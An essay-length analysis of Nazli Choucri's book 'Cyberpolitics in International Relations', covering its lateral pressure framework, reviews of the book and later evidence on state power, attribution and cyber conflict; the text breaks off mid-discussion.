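# Nazli Choucri's "Cyberpolitics in International Relations" (2012)

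## The book and its case for cyberspace as an arena of international politics

*Cyberpolitics in International Relations* (2012), by Nazli Choucri, is about how the internet has changed politics between states and how scholars of international relations (IR) should respond. IR is the academic study of politics among states and other actors across borders. Choucri, a political scientist who joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1969, had worked on war and peace and later on the environment. In the book she applies ideas from both subjects to cyberspace.

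In *Introducing Nazli Choucri*, an Exploring Geopolitics questionnaire about the book, Choucri gave the three questions behind it: how analysts of world politics can take explicit account of cyberspace, how they can connect the traditional international system to its online venues, and what cyberspace requires of IR theory. She offered the book as a baseline for later work and did not promise to settle these questions. Scholars had not agreed on the effects of cyberspace, or even on what counted as data or as a case.

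Choucri's definition of cyberspace has the internet at its core but also includes the computers it connects, the institutions that keep it running, and the experiences people have through it. Cyberpolitics is her term for contests in or over cyberspace about who gets what, when and how. It covers both politics *in* cyberspace, such as protesters organising through a social network, and politics *over* it, such as governments disputing who should run the internet's address system.

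The book has ten chapters in two parts. Choucri reprinted the table of contents in *The Final Report* (2015) on the research project behind it. In paraphrase, the chapters cover these subjects:

| Part | Chapter and its subject | First page |
|---|---|---|
| I. The challenge to theory and policy | 1. Opening chapter | 3 |
| | 2. Why theory is needed to study world politics | 25 |
| | 3. Cyberspace as a new field for IR | 49 |
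| | 4. Online content and the uses of shared knowledge | 71 |
| II. Politics online, level by level | 5. States, sorted by type, and their leanings online | 91 |
| | 6. Conflict between states and other actors, and the dangers it brings | 125 |
| | 7. How the same actors work together | 155 |
| | 8. Growth and its pressures on a planetary scale | 175 |
| | 9. Links between cyberspace and sustainable development | 205 |
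| | 10. Closing chapter, on where cyberpolitics may go | 221 |

Part II moves from the state to the whole planet. It spends 30 pages on conflict and 20 on cooperation. In the longest chapter, on states, Choucri uses lateral pressure theory, an account of why states expand beyond their borders, to sort countries into types.

### Where the book came from

The book's title had first appeared twelve years earlier, on Choucri's *Introduction* (2000), the opening article of an issue of the *International Political Science Review*. She described three converging trends: globalization, worldwide electronic connectivity, and new ways of sharing knowledge over networks. She thought their convergence was raising the importance of knowledge in the world economy and in power politics, and might force political scientists to rethink concepts such as power, representation and accountability. She was also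 hopeful, contending that people could use advances in internet technology to widen political communication, participation and decision making.

By 2012 Choucri's emphasis had changed, and she put new threats to national security first when she listed the book's main findings for Exploring Geopolitics. In the meantime, attacks on Estonian websites, Google and Iran's nuclear programme had made the news, and she had taken charge of a large research project funded by the US Department of Defense.

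That project was Explorations in Cyber International Relations (ECIR), a joint effort of MIT and Harvard that ran from 2009 to 2014, according to SoS-VO's *Nazli Choucri*, a profile page on a cybersecurity research site. The Minerva Initiative, which Defense Secretary Robert Gates had launched in 2008 to fund social science at universities, funded the project, and the Office of Naval Research administered the award. By early 2012 the project had 15 faculty members and senior researchers, according to *Lost in Cyberspace* (Choucri and Goldsmith, 2012). They included the computer scientist David Clark, who had led the development of the internet's architecture in the 1980s and worked with Choucri on the theory.

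Choucri and Daniel Goldsmith, a modeller on the project, described three gaps that it was meant to close. Theories of world politics dated from the twentieth century and centred on states. Data on cyber incidents were patchy, and the organisations that collected them did not agree on definitions. National leaders were relying on past policies to deal with a problem that had no precedent. Choucri said the project's primary mission was to help "the nation", meaning the United States, deal with cyber policy challenges. This helps to explain why so much of the surrounding work is about threats.

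### From low politics to high politics

IR scholars distinguish between low and high politics according to how much an issue matters to the state. Low politics covers background conditions and routine decisions, such as a technical standard for email. Choucri and Clark (2012), in *Integrating cyberspace and international relations*, define high politics as national security, core institutions, and the decision systems critical to a state's interests and values. Software that wrecks a uranium plant is an example of high politics.

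Choucri's central claim is that cyberspace has moved from the first category to the second. Late in Part I, she writes that cyberspace "is rapidly becoming politicized" (quoted in Thomas 2013, *Book Review*), with serious disputes about both the problems and the solutions. Her argument is roughly that the main theories of IR took shape around territory and sovereign states, but cyberspace fits badly with both. It also now bears on the things those theories are supposed to explain, such as security and power. She concludes that a theory that leaves cyberspace out will miss much of what is going on, so scholars have to include it.

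There is decent evidence that international relations had neglected cyberspace. Robert Reardon and Choucri searched 26 policy and political science journals for the years 2001 to 2010 and found 49 articles on cyberspace and information technology, most of them in policy journals. That is about one article per journal every five years. The count cannot show, however, that the old theories would have failed if anyone had applied them to cyberspace.

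Choucri attributes only some changes in international politics to cyberspace. In the slides for her MIT course, *International Relations in the Cyber Age* (2015), she first lists changes left by the twentieth century: many new sovereign states, more and bigger international institutions, a larger private sector, and new non-state actors. "None of this is due to cyberspace", she notes. She then lists twenty-first-century changes, all of which she attributes to cyberspace: new vulnerabilities, a changed calculus of power, dominant private companies online, and disputes over internet institutions that the United States created. That seems too strong, at least for the calculus of power, which China's economic rise would have altered even without the internet.

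### Seven features of cyberspace

The book's case depends most on the claim that cyberspace fits badly with state-centred theory. Choucri lists seven features of cyberspace to support it. In the final report she writes that these features challenge sovereignty, authority and jurisdiction, but she names these principles as a group, so matching each feature with one assumption about states takes some interpretation.

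*Temporality* is the replacement of ordinary time by near-instant action. It challenges the assumption that governments set the pace of a crisis and have time to deliberate. During the Arab Spring, the wave of revolts that began in Tunisia in December 2010, dissidents used online tools to spread messages faster and more widely, while regimes blocked content and gathered intelligence on the same networks. Goldsmith and his colleague Michael Siegel simulated this race.

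Choucri uses the term *physicality* for the way cyberspace gets around geography. Stuxnet, malicious software that came to light in 2010, reportedly damaged Iran's uranium enrichment facilities without any army or aircraft crossing the border, although strategists had long assumed that distance and frontiers give a state some protection. Choucri later qualified the point in an interview that McAlvany (2015) published as *December 31, 2014; Nazli Choucri*, where she brought up undersea cables and internet exchange points, the buildings where networks connect to one another. Geography still matters, though at fewer places, because a state can eavesdrop on an exchange point in its territory or shut it down.

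*Permeation* means that online activity penetrates boundaries and jurisdictions. In 2010 Google announced that intruders, apparently operating from China, had tried to steal valuable information from it and from a range of technology, security and defense firms. A sovereign state is supposed to decide what crosses its border and enforce its law inside it, but neither power was much use to the firms' home governments in this case.

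*Fluidity* refers to constant shifts and reconfigurations. Choucri and Goldsmith observed that English, long the dominant language online, had fallen to under 30 percent of internet users by 2012. If the population of a domain changes that quickly, treaties and theories that assume a stable set of players will soon be outdated. Fluidity is the least convincing of the seven characteristics because it distinguishes cyberspace least clearly from trade or migration, which also keep shifting.

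*Participation* means lower barriers to activism and political expression. Choucri and Goldsmith point to Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, and to Al Qaeda's webmasters, who reached a world audience without state backing. Both examples challenge the idea that states are the actors that count in world politics.

*Attribution* is the difficulty of linking an action to whoever did it. In 2007 attackers overwhelmed the websites of Estonian government agencies, banks and media firms. Some Estonian officials blamed Russia, but nobody proved it. Choucri told McAlvany that tracing an attack to a machine still does not identify the person who used it. Her preferred example of a policy this weakens is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. In the Cold War, deterrence involved two states with similar capabilities, known identities and a shared fear of escalation.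 A government cannot threaten an attacker it cannot identify, and Choucri concluded that deterrence would need substantial changes before anyone could use it online. Her collaborator Clark saw a different difficulty. He and Susan Landau called one of their papers "The Problem Isn't Attribution; It's Multi-stage Attacks", and they opposed proposals to redesign the internet so that every packet of data could be traced to a person.

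Finally, *accountability* concerns how online action bypasses established mechanisms of responsibility. States normally assume that a government will answer for harm that comes from its territory. The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime tries to harmonise criminal law and prosecution across countries. By 2012, 32 states had ratified it, but China and Russia had not signed, so its procedures did not bind two of the countries that mattered most.

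The list is loose and works better as a checklist of difficulties than as a definition of cyberspace. Attribution and accountability overlap, since it is hard to hold an unknown attacker responsible. Choucri added an eighth item, ubiquity, when she described the book for Exploring Geopolitics, and elsewhere in the final report she gives a version without fluidity or accountability.

A sceptic could also argue that some of the examples fit a theory about rivalry between states. In Estonia, in the Google case and in Stuxnet, suspicion fell on governments. Choucri and Goldsmith themselves note the view of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, that only an attacker with a state's support could have carried out Stuxnet. If states are behind the most serious incidents, such a theory can explain them as uses of a new kind of weapon. Assange and the Arab Spring are harder to explain this way,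 as is the fact that private organisations run most of the internet, which Choucri and Goldsmith count among the project's most significant findings.

### Four levels of analysis

IR scholars usually explain events at one of three levels of analysis, or "images": the individual, the state, and the international system. In her course slides, Choucri adds a fourth, the global system. The international system consists of states and other organisations in their dealings with each other. The global system is the whole that contains them and the natural environment. She also expands the subject matter of traditional theory, which covers only the human system, to three domains: human, natural and cyber.

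At the individual level, Choucri sees people gaining a political voice, often anonymously. She told McAlvany that for the first time in history individuals everywhere have equal access to publicly available knowledge. That overstates the case, since her own writing on development treats barriers to access as a major obstacle.

Choucri describes states as latecomers to cyberspace. According to Thomas, the book covers their attempts to regulate it with techniques designed for physical space, as well as the gains they can make by putting government services online. The older techniques can backfire. Choucri pointed out in the interview that a government that shuts down networks to stop a protest usually damages its own economy.

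Choucri sees non-state actors gaining power in the international system and the internet becoming less centred on the United States. Older bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, question the legitimacy of the newer private bodies that manage the internet. Online conflict also creates demand for cooperation, and Choucri reports a growing push for global norms.

At the global level, Choucri draws on her work on the environment. According to Thomas, she compares the internet with the natural environment as a commons, a resource that many people share. She also expects cyberspace and sustainable development to converge as policy concerns, although they began as independent processes. *The Convergence of Cyberspace and Sustainability*, which she published in E-International Relations before the book, includes a table of four cases that crosses cyber access with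 sustainability. She anticipated that development strategies would move towards the case in which a country has both, if barriers to access came down and governments accepted sustainable development as their leading goal. Those are large conditions, so the prediction is modest. Another novelty at this level is a civil society that reaches across borders. Choucri argued that a state can deal with its own citizens' groups but not with their ties to groups elsewhere.

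### What the existing theories can explain

Chapter 2 of the book is about theory, and Choucri's slides from 2015 compare the main schools. Realists explain world politics by the pursuit of power and security among states, so they can address cyber weapons and military competition. But in Choucri's description, they treat government as autonomous and centred on security, and they consider only technological change that affects power and the military. She asks how far their "kinetic logic of power", the logic of physical force, applies to a virtual domain. Much of the internet grew up as civilian technology in private hands, so realists who considered only such change would have noticed it late.

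Choucri has a different criticism of liberals, who see politics as competition among organised interests. They expect change to be gradual and technology to bring societies together, and they do not make the sources of change a central issue. Both expectations look doubtful for the internet, which grew quickly and which people use for sabotage as well as trade.

Institutionalists study how rules produce repeated behaviour. Choucri's notes describe rules as frozen decisions, and institutions as both reflecting and shaping the power and preferences of their members. This approach suits disputes over who should govern the internet, but it helps less where the rules are still forming or where companies and engineers write them instead of states. Constructivists argue that international politics changes when the beliefs and identities of domestic actors change. They are well placed to explain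 why governments disagree about what counts as a threat online, for instance why Russia worries about "information war" while Western governments worry about crime. But in Choucri's summary they treat ideas as the cause of change, rather than power, security or institutions, which largely leaves out the ownership of cables and servers. She does not state these limits explicitly for either school, but they follow from her descriptions.

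Choucri does not reject the old theories. She notes that different theories capture different potentials of cyberspace, and she wants theory that is less centred on the state and has room for international organisations and networks. She proposes lateral pressure theory, which starts from growth inside a country.

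## How lateral pressure theory was extended to cyberspace, and what reviewers said

Lateral pressure theory is much older than the internet as most people know it. Choucri began developing it around 1970 with Robert North, the political scientist who first formulated it, to explain why countries go to war. Choucri and North (1972), in *Dynamics of international conflict*, started from a long list of causes that other writers had proposed, including aggressive instincts, the search for seaports and the drive for imperial control. They thought most of these probably mattered, but the causes also affected one another, so nobody could say how much each contributed. They set out to measure each cause's contribution and called their first findings tentative.

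### From growth at home to war abroad

Lateral pressure theory begins with three "master variables" inside a country: population, resources and technology. People need food, fuel and materials, and a society with more advanced technology uses more of them per person. If the country cannot meet these demands from its own resources, it looks outside its borders. How far it can expand depends on capabilities such as its wealth, ships and army. Other countries are expanding for the same reasons, so their spheres of influence eventually meet. Hostility can start there and may escalate into violence.

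Wils, Kamiya and Choucri (1998), in *Threats to sustainability*, wrote the first part of this chain as a formula:

LP = f(T × P / R)

LP is lateral pressure, T is the level of technology, P is population and R is natural resources. The top of the fraction represents what a society needs, and the bottom represents what it has. Doubling either population or technology doubles the ratio, and doubling resources halves it. The letter f means that pressure depends on this ratio in a way the modeller still has to specify.

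Lateral pressure does not have to end in war. In the 1998 model, trade and bargaining give a country a less violent way to get what it needs, while a military build-up makes fighting more likely. The build-up can happen without any change of policy. If a country always spends 5 percent of its GDP on its military, its military spending rises from $15 billion to $25 billion as GDP grows from $300 billion to $500 billion.

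Technology can therefore either raise or lower the risk of conflict. It increases demand for resources and funds weapons, but it also improves a country's position in trade. Under the theory, technological progress alone is not enough to predict whether a country will fight or trade. This means the theory can fit very different histories, but it is also hard to refute unless researchers specify beforehand the steps that lead from technology to conflict or trade.

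Lateral pressure theory has a fair amount of quantitative work behind it. Choucri and Gaurav Agarwal (2017), in *The Theory of Lateral Pressure*, count six phases of this work. The first used a system of equations to study several countries over the 45 years before the First World War, and then turned to rivalry among the powers after 1945. The second followed Japan through more than a century and two world wars. In these cases industrialising states competed for land, raw materials and markets, so a theory of this kind ought to do best on them.

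The third phase used computer simulation, as did a related model by Wils and her colleagues, which covered seven countries in southern Africa and six members of the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies. Their model produced several situations in which conflict reinforced itself, because violence released some pressure but also raised the risk of more violence. The user sets the underlying growth rates of population and technology, which conflict then modifies. The simulations therefore show what the theory implies under those assumptions, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The theory was extended to cyberspace only in the sixth phase.

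### Six types of state

Choucri sorts states into six profiles, one for each possible ordering of the three master variables (population, resources and technology) by relative size. Profile 1, for example, contains states with more resources than population and more population than technology.

For the comparison, Wils and colleagues followed earlier studies and measured population by number of people, technology by GDP (in some cases adjusted for local prices), and resources by total land area. They acknowledged that land area was a stand-in for the index they would have preferred, which would have included farmland, water, minerals and fuel, but consistent worldwide data existed only for land area and the value of mineral reserves. Such an index would show Middle Eastern countries' resources growing sharply in the twentieth century as oil became more valuable, while their land area stayed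 the same.

Measuring people, dollars and square kilometres as shares of the world total makes them comparable. An invented state with 3 percent of the world's resources, 1 percent of its population and 0.5 percent of its technology falls in Profile 1, because its share of resources is the largest and its share of technology the smallest. Under the 1998 measures, its people have half the world's average income and three times the average amount of land.

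The same arithmetic works for every profile. If GDP stands for technology and land for resources, the six orderings amount to six combinations of familiar statistics:

| Order of the state's world shares | GDP per person, against the world average | Land per person, against the world average | GDP per unit of land, against the world average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources, population, technology (Profile 1) | Below | Above | Below |
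| Population, resources, technology | Below | Below | Below |
| Population, technology, resources | Below | Below | Above |
| Resources, technology, population | Above | Above | Below |
| Technology, resources, population | Above | Above | Above |
| Technology, population, resources | Above | Below | Above |

For the invented state, the formula (technology times population divided by resources) gives about 0.17. If the state's resource and technology shares were swapped, so that it had 3 percent of the world's technology and 0.5 percent of its resources, the result would be 6, or 36 times as much. According to the theory, technologically advanced countries with little land should push outward hardest.

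An ordering leaves out size, though. If the invented state doubled all three of its shares, the ratio in the formula would double too, but the state would still be in Profile 1. Orderings are also crude near the dividing lines, where a tiny change in population can move a country from one profile to another. Choucri and Wickboldt (2006), in *Profiles of states as fuzzy sets*, addressed the second problem with fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of membership in a category. A borderline country can then be partly in one profile and partly in the next, and researchers can follow its movement over time. Choucri and Wickboldt hoped this would help people spot conflict-prone groupings of states before a war began.

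### The book's evidence on states online

According to Sambur's (2016) Turkish-language review, Choucri brings cyberspace into lateral pressure theory through its effect on demands. Access to cyberspace changes what people need and want, and lets them express it in a space much larger than their usual surroundings. Governments then struggle to find the capacity and resources to meet the growing demands. They also cannot easily enter another state's sovereign domain on their own to relieve the pressure, so in Sambur's reading, Choucri sees multilateral action as the new paradigm.

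This is a reasonable extension of the first half of the theory. Villagers who get online can compare their government with others and may start asking for things they had not known about. The second half, in which demands lead to expansion abroad and expansion leads to rivalry, needs evidence about what different types of state do online.

According to Thomas (2013), Choucri presents data for each of the six profiles, including GDP per capita and life expectancy, but she examines trends in cyberpolitics using these secondary measures rather than the profiles themselves. She finds, for example, that effective e-government (public services delivered online) is associated with GDP per capita but not with government stability. Thomas found such results interesting but objected that they "fail to leverage the full power of the lateral pressure theory".

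The finding is plausible. Online services cost money and need citizens with connections and devices, all of which are easier to come by in a rich country. A stable government may have little reason to offer online services, particularly if it is stable because voters cannot remove it. However, Thomas reports no coefficients, and a correlation with national income doesn't show whether the cause is money, education or existing networks.

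His objection is mostly right, although GDP per capita does capture part of a profile. With the 1998 measures, a state whose technology share exceeds its population share has above-average GDP per person, so a correlation with income uses one of the three comparisons that make up a profile. It leaves out the two that involve resources. Without those, the theory is reduced to the claim that richer countries do more online, which many people would have guessed anyway.

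A better test would compare countries with similar incomes but different amounts of land or other resources. If the resource-poor countries were consistently more active abroad through cyberspace, the theory would explain something that income could not. Otherwise, the profiles would add little to what income already explains.

E-government is also a poor test of the theory, because lateral pressure is about activity beyond a state's boundaries, and a website for renewing a driving licence serves people inside them. Even a perfect match between profiles and e-government would be weak evidence of expansion. More relevant outcomes would be ownership of foreign networks, the reach of a country's online companies, or intrusions into computers abroad.

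### The papers of 2016 and 2017

After the book, Choucri and Agarwal (2016) refined the measures of the theory's core concepts in *The Theory of Lateral Pressure Highlights of Quantification & Empirical Analysis*. They said all of that material concerned the world before the internet, then turned "briefly" to their results so far on lateral pressure in cyberspace.

That order suggests Thomas's objection still had force four years after the book. The theory had gained better measures, but Choucri and Agarwal had built them for the older, physical world. Their 2017 paper gives a similar impression, because it describes the early phases by their methods and cases, such as the econometric study of Japan, but describes the cyber phase more loosely, as an examination of "new realities" and how these interact with the traditional international order.

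Choucri and Agarwal also changed the definition of lateral pressure. In 2016 they attributed it to "individuals and societies", and in the 2017 version to "states, firms, and other entities". Naming firms makes sense for cyberspace, where private companies run most of the infrastructure. A search company that enters fifty national markets is expanding its activity beyond established boundaries, just as a navy does when it acquires foreign bases.

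But the theory's causal variables are harder to apply to companies. In the same 2017 paper, Choucri and Agarwal still describe the master variables as shaping the profiles of states. A country has a population, a territory and a GDP. For a company, "population" could mean employees, customers or users, and these numbers can differ by a factor of thousands. "Resources" might mean cash, data or computing power. The same company could fit different profiles depending on which measures are used. Until someone settles on measures, the theory describes what firms do without explaining why one expands faster than another.

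### Expansion in a domain without clear borders

The theory's definitions create a more basic difficulty, which Thomas does not raise. In the original account, states expand across territorial borders, and conflict begins where their spheres of influence meet. Applying the theory therefore requires locating both the border and the meeting point. According to the publisher's summary, Choucri counts borders and boundaries among the concepts that cyberspace has challenged. If these have become unclear, it is hard to tell when a state has expanded.

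In the theory's defence, the "established boundaries" in its definition do not have to be lines on a map. They could be the limits of a court's jurisdiction or of a user's permission to enter a network. Someone who breaks into a foreign company's servers has crossed a boundary of this kind, and the servers are also physically in some country. Researchers had also studied how states produce greenhouse gases, which spread across borders without anybody sending them, in the theory's fourth phase. Emissions are easier to trace to a country than a cyberattack is, but this work shows that the theory already covered more than armies and colonies.

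The theory's step from contact to conflict is harder to defend online. Two states cannot both have exclusive control of the same port, but two intelligence services can copy the same files from the same computer without noticing each other. Overlapping spheres of influence are normal online, so overlap alone is a poor predictor of conflict. The theory should work better where control is exclusive, as with authority over the internet's address system, so it suits what Choucri calls politics *over* cyberspace better than politics *in* it.

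The formula also measures resources by land area, which doesn't capture the skilled people, computers and connection an online operation needs. Nor does it apply to someone like Assange, who had no territory or population of his own.

Meicen Sun, a researcher on the politics of cyberspace, noted that most work on state control of the internet looks at its top layer, the applications that people use directly. Her preliminary results suggest that divisions between states in the physical world do not closely match those in cyberspace. If that holds up, analysts could not predict where states will clash online from where they clash on land. The finding does not rule out lateral pressure online, but researchers would have to measure online spheres of influence separately.

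Choucri seems to have felt some of this difficulty. In 2014 she told MIT News, in *Modeling cyberspace control worldwide*, that the internet's structure was "at variance with what I know about politics and power", because so much of it is autonomous at the lower levels. A theory that starts from the profile of a whole state will tend to miss activity that begins at those levels.

### Reception of the book

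Thomas was more impressed by the book's framework than by its numbers. He thought its great strength was that Choucri works through the four levels of analysis in turn, and he called the coverage thorough, concise and accessible to any interested reader. He recommended it especially to practitioners of international affairs. He noted that Choucri avoids technical detail about computing and strong conclusions, which he thought appropriate for a book that lays the groundwork for a new field.

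Thomas's review is favourable, but he was not a specialist in the theory. He was an economics student at Harvard, writing in the *International Public Management Review*, a public administration journal. His criticism of the statistics is credible because anyone can check the reasoning. His judgement that the analysis is "thorough and convincing" is harder to rely on, especially since he had just said that the empirical part did not make full use of the theory.

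Sambur, a psychology professor at Yıldırım Beyazıt University in Turkey, also praised the book. He called it a very valuable source for understanding cyberpolitics and commended its discussion of the link between the cyber revolution and sustainable development. His main reservation was that Choucri emphasizes cooperation and interaction, when cyberspace is also a realm of power that rivals fight over. This is a fair reminder but a slightly odd criticism, because the book also examines conflict in cyberspace, and lateral pressure is itself a theory of how rivalry arises.

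Sambur also presents Choucri as more radical than she is. He credits her with the view that traditional politics and international relations no longer exist and only their cyber versions remain. Choucri wanted to connect the traditional system to cyberspace, which assumes that the traditional system still exists. He also seems to misunderstand her use of "image" to mean a level of analysis. He writes that cyberspace is not a realm of real beings and then treats individuals and states as "cyber images" within it.

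He also concludes from the book that cyberspace cannot be controlled and that governments waste their effort when they set up bodies to regulate it. Choucri was more cautious. She told MIT News that cyberspace was "very difficult to control", and she treated it as an open question whether it would stay relatively open or become more compartmentalised, as in China.

The publisher promoted the book with an endorsement from Joseph Nye, the Harvard political scientist known for the idea of soft power. Nye was not an independent reviewer, since Choucri lists him in the final report as a member of ECIR's core research team from the start. A search for reviews of the 2012 book in leading IR journals found none.

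## Who holds power in cyberspace: the book's claims and the evidence since

Choucri's claims about power online do not depend on lateral pressure theory, so they could be right even if the theory explains little about cyberspace. She told MIT News that in traditional international relations "the individual has very little leverage on anything", because countries and other big organisations are the major players. She thought cyberspace had given individuals and groups leverage everywhere, including outside the industrial countries.

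The strong version of Choucri's argument is that governments lose several of their usual advantages at once online. A small group can disrupt networks and commerce from far away, and Choucri and Goldsmith thought it could do so with "relatively little fear of discovery". If so, deterrence is much weaker. The government also doesn't own most of the network, so it often needs a company's help to trace an intruder or block a message.

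WikiLeaks is Choucri's clearest example, because it published secrets that powerful governments wanted to keep. Her final report includes an analysis of the case that divides the internet into four layers: physical equipment, logical rules for moving data, information, and users. WikiLeaks and Anonymous, a loose collective of hackers, had no territory or army, but together they reached most of this system. WikiLeaks worked on the information layer. Anonymous then flooded websites with traffic, which attacked the equipment and its ability to carry data.

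The Arab revolts of 2011 are a more mixed case, since regimes used the same networks as protesters. But even when the authorities shut down the internet, protesters kept organising by switching to traditional phone lines. Stuxnet shows how well an attacker can hide. Many people blamed Israel or the United States, but about two years after the software began to spread, Choucri and Goldsmith still described its origin as disputed.

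### Who runs the internet

Private bodies also do much of the work that people might expect governments to do. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is an American nonprofit that manages the domain name system, which translates a web address into the number that computers use to find the site. Someone has to keep these translations consistent, or the same address could take users in two countries to different sites.

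The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) works on protocols, the technical rules for how data travels. It grew out of US-funded meetings of computer scientists and engineers in the mid-1980s and became a voluntary association in 1993, according to *International Cyberpolitics* (Banta 2020), a survey of research on states and the internet.

The United States chose this arrangement. In 1998 its Commerce Department began handing management of the address system to ICANN, then a new organization, but it kept oversight until 2016. So when Choucri wrote the book, a private body ran the system with the permission of one government.

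Other governments had reason to object to ICANN, which is subject to American law. China is one participant there among companies, engineers and campaigners, whereas it negotiates as a sovereign equal in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), an organisation of states. Choucri and Goldsmith reported that China and like-minded states favoured the ITU and the Internet Governance Forum, a UN discussion forum, while the US and its allies preferred ICANN and the IETF. China and Russia also proposed the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, which they shared with four Central Asian states, as a replacement for the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention.

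Choucri told MIT News that governments were arguing about internet management and security in separate talks, and that it was "really important that the talks converge". This makes sense because a government that sees foreign websites as a security threat will also want a say over the system that directs people to them.

### Four possible futures

Choucri built her account of the future on two questions: whether sovereign states or private bodies will govern cyberspace, and whether those involved will lean towards conflict or cooperation. The answers give four combinations:

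| | Mostly conflict | Mostly cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Sovereign control** | Garrison state | Cyber grand bargain |
| **Private control** | Cyber anarchy | Global cyber commons |

In a garrison state, governments treat their networks as territory to defend. In a cyber grand bargain, governments stay in charge but agree on common rules. In cyber anarchy, private actors fight without an effective authority above them. In a global cyber commons, private actors manage a shared resource together.

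Choucri offers these as models and does not predict which will come about. In the final report she suggests using them to anticipate shifts in the distribution of power and new disputes over governance. They are useful for this, although each question allows only one answer for the whole of cyberspace.

Choucri did express expectations separately. She and Goldsmith thought coordination would probably develop more slowly than threats in the short run. In a 2013 paper quoted by MIT News, Choucri and two colleagues also expected institutions to react to crises instead of planning ahead. Her long-run expectations were more hopeful. She thought the world's population would become "much more assertive", and in a later passage quoted by Banta, she and Clark suggested that wider participation online might create demand for governance beyond territorial sovereignty. Together, these expectations seem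 to describe a period close to cyber anarchy followed by movement towards cooperation, though Choucri does not tie them to the four models in this way.

### The return of the state

In the research that Banta surveys, early writers on the internet and world politics expected power to spread away from states. Later writers increasingly studied how states resisted this, learned to use the internet for their own purposes, and tried to shape it. Joseph Nye had predicted that states would remain dominant but would be joined by more actors of other kinds.

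Ronald Deibert and his colleagues documented the change in a series of reports on censorship. Authoritarian governments began by blocking access and filtering content, then added surveillance, propaganda, and rules on registration and licensing. China went furthest, requiring users to register under their real names, paying people to post comments supporting the government, and punishing the spread of "rumours".

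Democracies took part too. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an American intelligence contractor, revealed that the US National Security Agency was running a vast surveillance programme with the cooperation of many companies. Countries as different as Brazil, Germany and Iran responded by strengthening their digital borders. Authoritarian governments could now answer American criticism by pointing to the NSA's surveillance.

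The revelations support a second objection, which concerns private control itself. According to Banta, scholars including Madeline Carr, Mark Raymond and Laura DeNardis have questioned whether multi-stakeholder governance is the shared rule-making among governments, companies, engineers and civil society that its supporters describe. They argue that in key ways it often serves the United States and its allies. Daniel McCarthy explains that this could work without direct orders, because states that influence the internet's design gain "the power to create power" by affecting what everyone else can do on it.

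If these scholars are right, the rows of Choucri's table are less distinct than they look, because private control may be one way for a powerful state to rule. The US government appears to have benefited from having the largest internet companies and ICANN on its territory. But that doesn't mean it controls them, and companies that cooperate can later stop. Choucri partly anticipated this point, writing that the internet was no longer in "US hands" because its success had empowered others.

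The return of states is consistent with Choucri's observation that they were trying to reassert control, but it counts against her stronger statement that the state "no longer dominates the international landscape". States have adapted better than that suggests. For example, one scholar predicted in 2003 that online commerce would force governments to exercise their tax powers internationally. According to Banta, governments mostly stretched their domestic tax laws instead, and international coordination stalled.

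### Whether attackers stay hidden

Attackers seem to stay hidden less often than Choucri expected. Banta reports a growing recognition that the attribution problem is "less dire than previously thought", and cites work by Aaron Brantly and by Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay. Lindsay knew Choucri's case, having been a doctoral student on her project.

In one of Choucri's examples, the US State Department publicly criticised China and called for new norms on the internet after Google reported the intrusions of 2010. The department had not proved who carried them out, but it was confident enough to respond diplomatically.

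Researchers can now also count attacks that someone has publicly attributed to a state. Ruohonen (2020), in *Do Cyber Capabilities and Cyber Power Incentivize International Cooperation?*, used such a count from a Harvard index of national cyber power. The existence of these cases suggests that attribution is not hopeless. However, the count leaves out attacks that nobody has attributed, so it doesn't measure how many attackers remain unknown.

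Attackers have adapted by making responsibility harder to prove. At a UN meeting in July 2026, governments said that the lines between state operations, criminal groups and politically motivated hackers were increasingly blurred, and that states use proxies for plausible deniability. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a set of meeting summaries from the UN's disarmament research institute, reports both points.

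Deniability protects an attacker less than anonymity does. A government may be fairly sure which rival hired a criminal group but lack the evidence to convince a neutral country. Being fairly sure may be enough for deterrence, since a government can retaliate without meeting a court's standard of proof. Choucri's argument therefore holds up better for unknown individuals than for the rival states that worry defence ministries most.

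### Whether cyberspace favours the weak

Banta concludes that online conflict has not favoured the attacker or led to highly destructive attacks, contrary to what many early writers expected. He cites Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, who studied cyber conflict between rival states, for the general observation that much the same restraints apply to highly damaging cyberweapons as to conventional force. But states do have many more ways to harm each other short of war.

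Lindsay argues that states show restraint because opponents can fight in cyberspace only if both are connected to it, and all-out cyberwar would probably wreck the network for everyone. He therefore expects attacks to become "more devious, but less damaging". The explanation works best for countries that depend heavily on the internet, since a poorly connected government or a group that wants to cause chaos has less to lose if the network fails.

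Restraint between rival states also does not show who has the advantage, since two governments could hold back from attacking each other while the same criminal gang robs both. Valeriano and Maness's evidence counts against predictions of catastrophic war between states, but it has much less bearing on Choucri's claim that small groups can threaten large ones.

Her own examples weaken the claim more. If Israel or the United States made Stuxnet, a stronger state used cyberspace to sabotage a weaker one. If Stuxnet needed a state's support, as Kaspersky Lab believed, it is also a poor example of low barriers to entry. WikiLeaks, another of her examples, had embarrassed one powerful state, but Banta writes that many of its major activities were effectively at the behest of a Russian effort to help elect Donald Trump in 2016.

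Ransomware is better evidence for Choucri. Criminals use it to lock a victim's data and demand payment. According to UNIDIR, the EU, Germany and Thailand were among those at the July 2026 meeting who called it the most acute and financially damaging threat. Speakers mentioned attacks on Ireland in 2021 and Tonga in 2023. Interpol warned that criminals were selling malicious software as a service, which lets buyers carry out attacks without knowing how to write the software. Delegates also said that AI makes attacks easier for those with few resources.

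These statements by diplomats and police do not measure how power has shifted, but they make it hard to deny that a small group can now do serious harm to a state. Choucri offers little evidence that such a group can also make a state change its policy. Collecting a ransom, for example, would not give a ransomware gang influence over how Ireland is governed.

### Whether powerful states cooperate less

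The grand bargain, in the top right of Choucri's table, depends on powerful states cooperating. They may not, because a country with strong cyber forces has less need of other countries' promises. Ruohonen tested this idea on 29 countries, along with the ideas that countries cooperate less if they use or advertise cyber power and that small states cooperate more.

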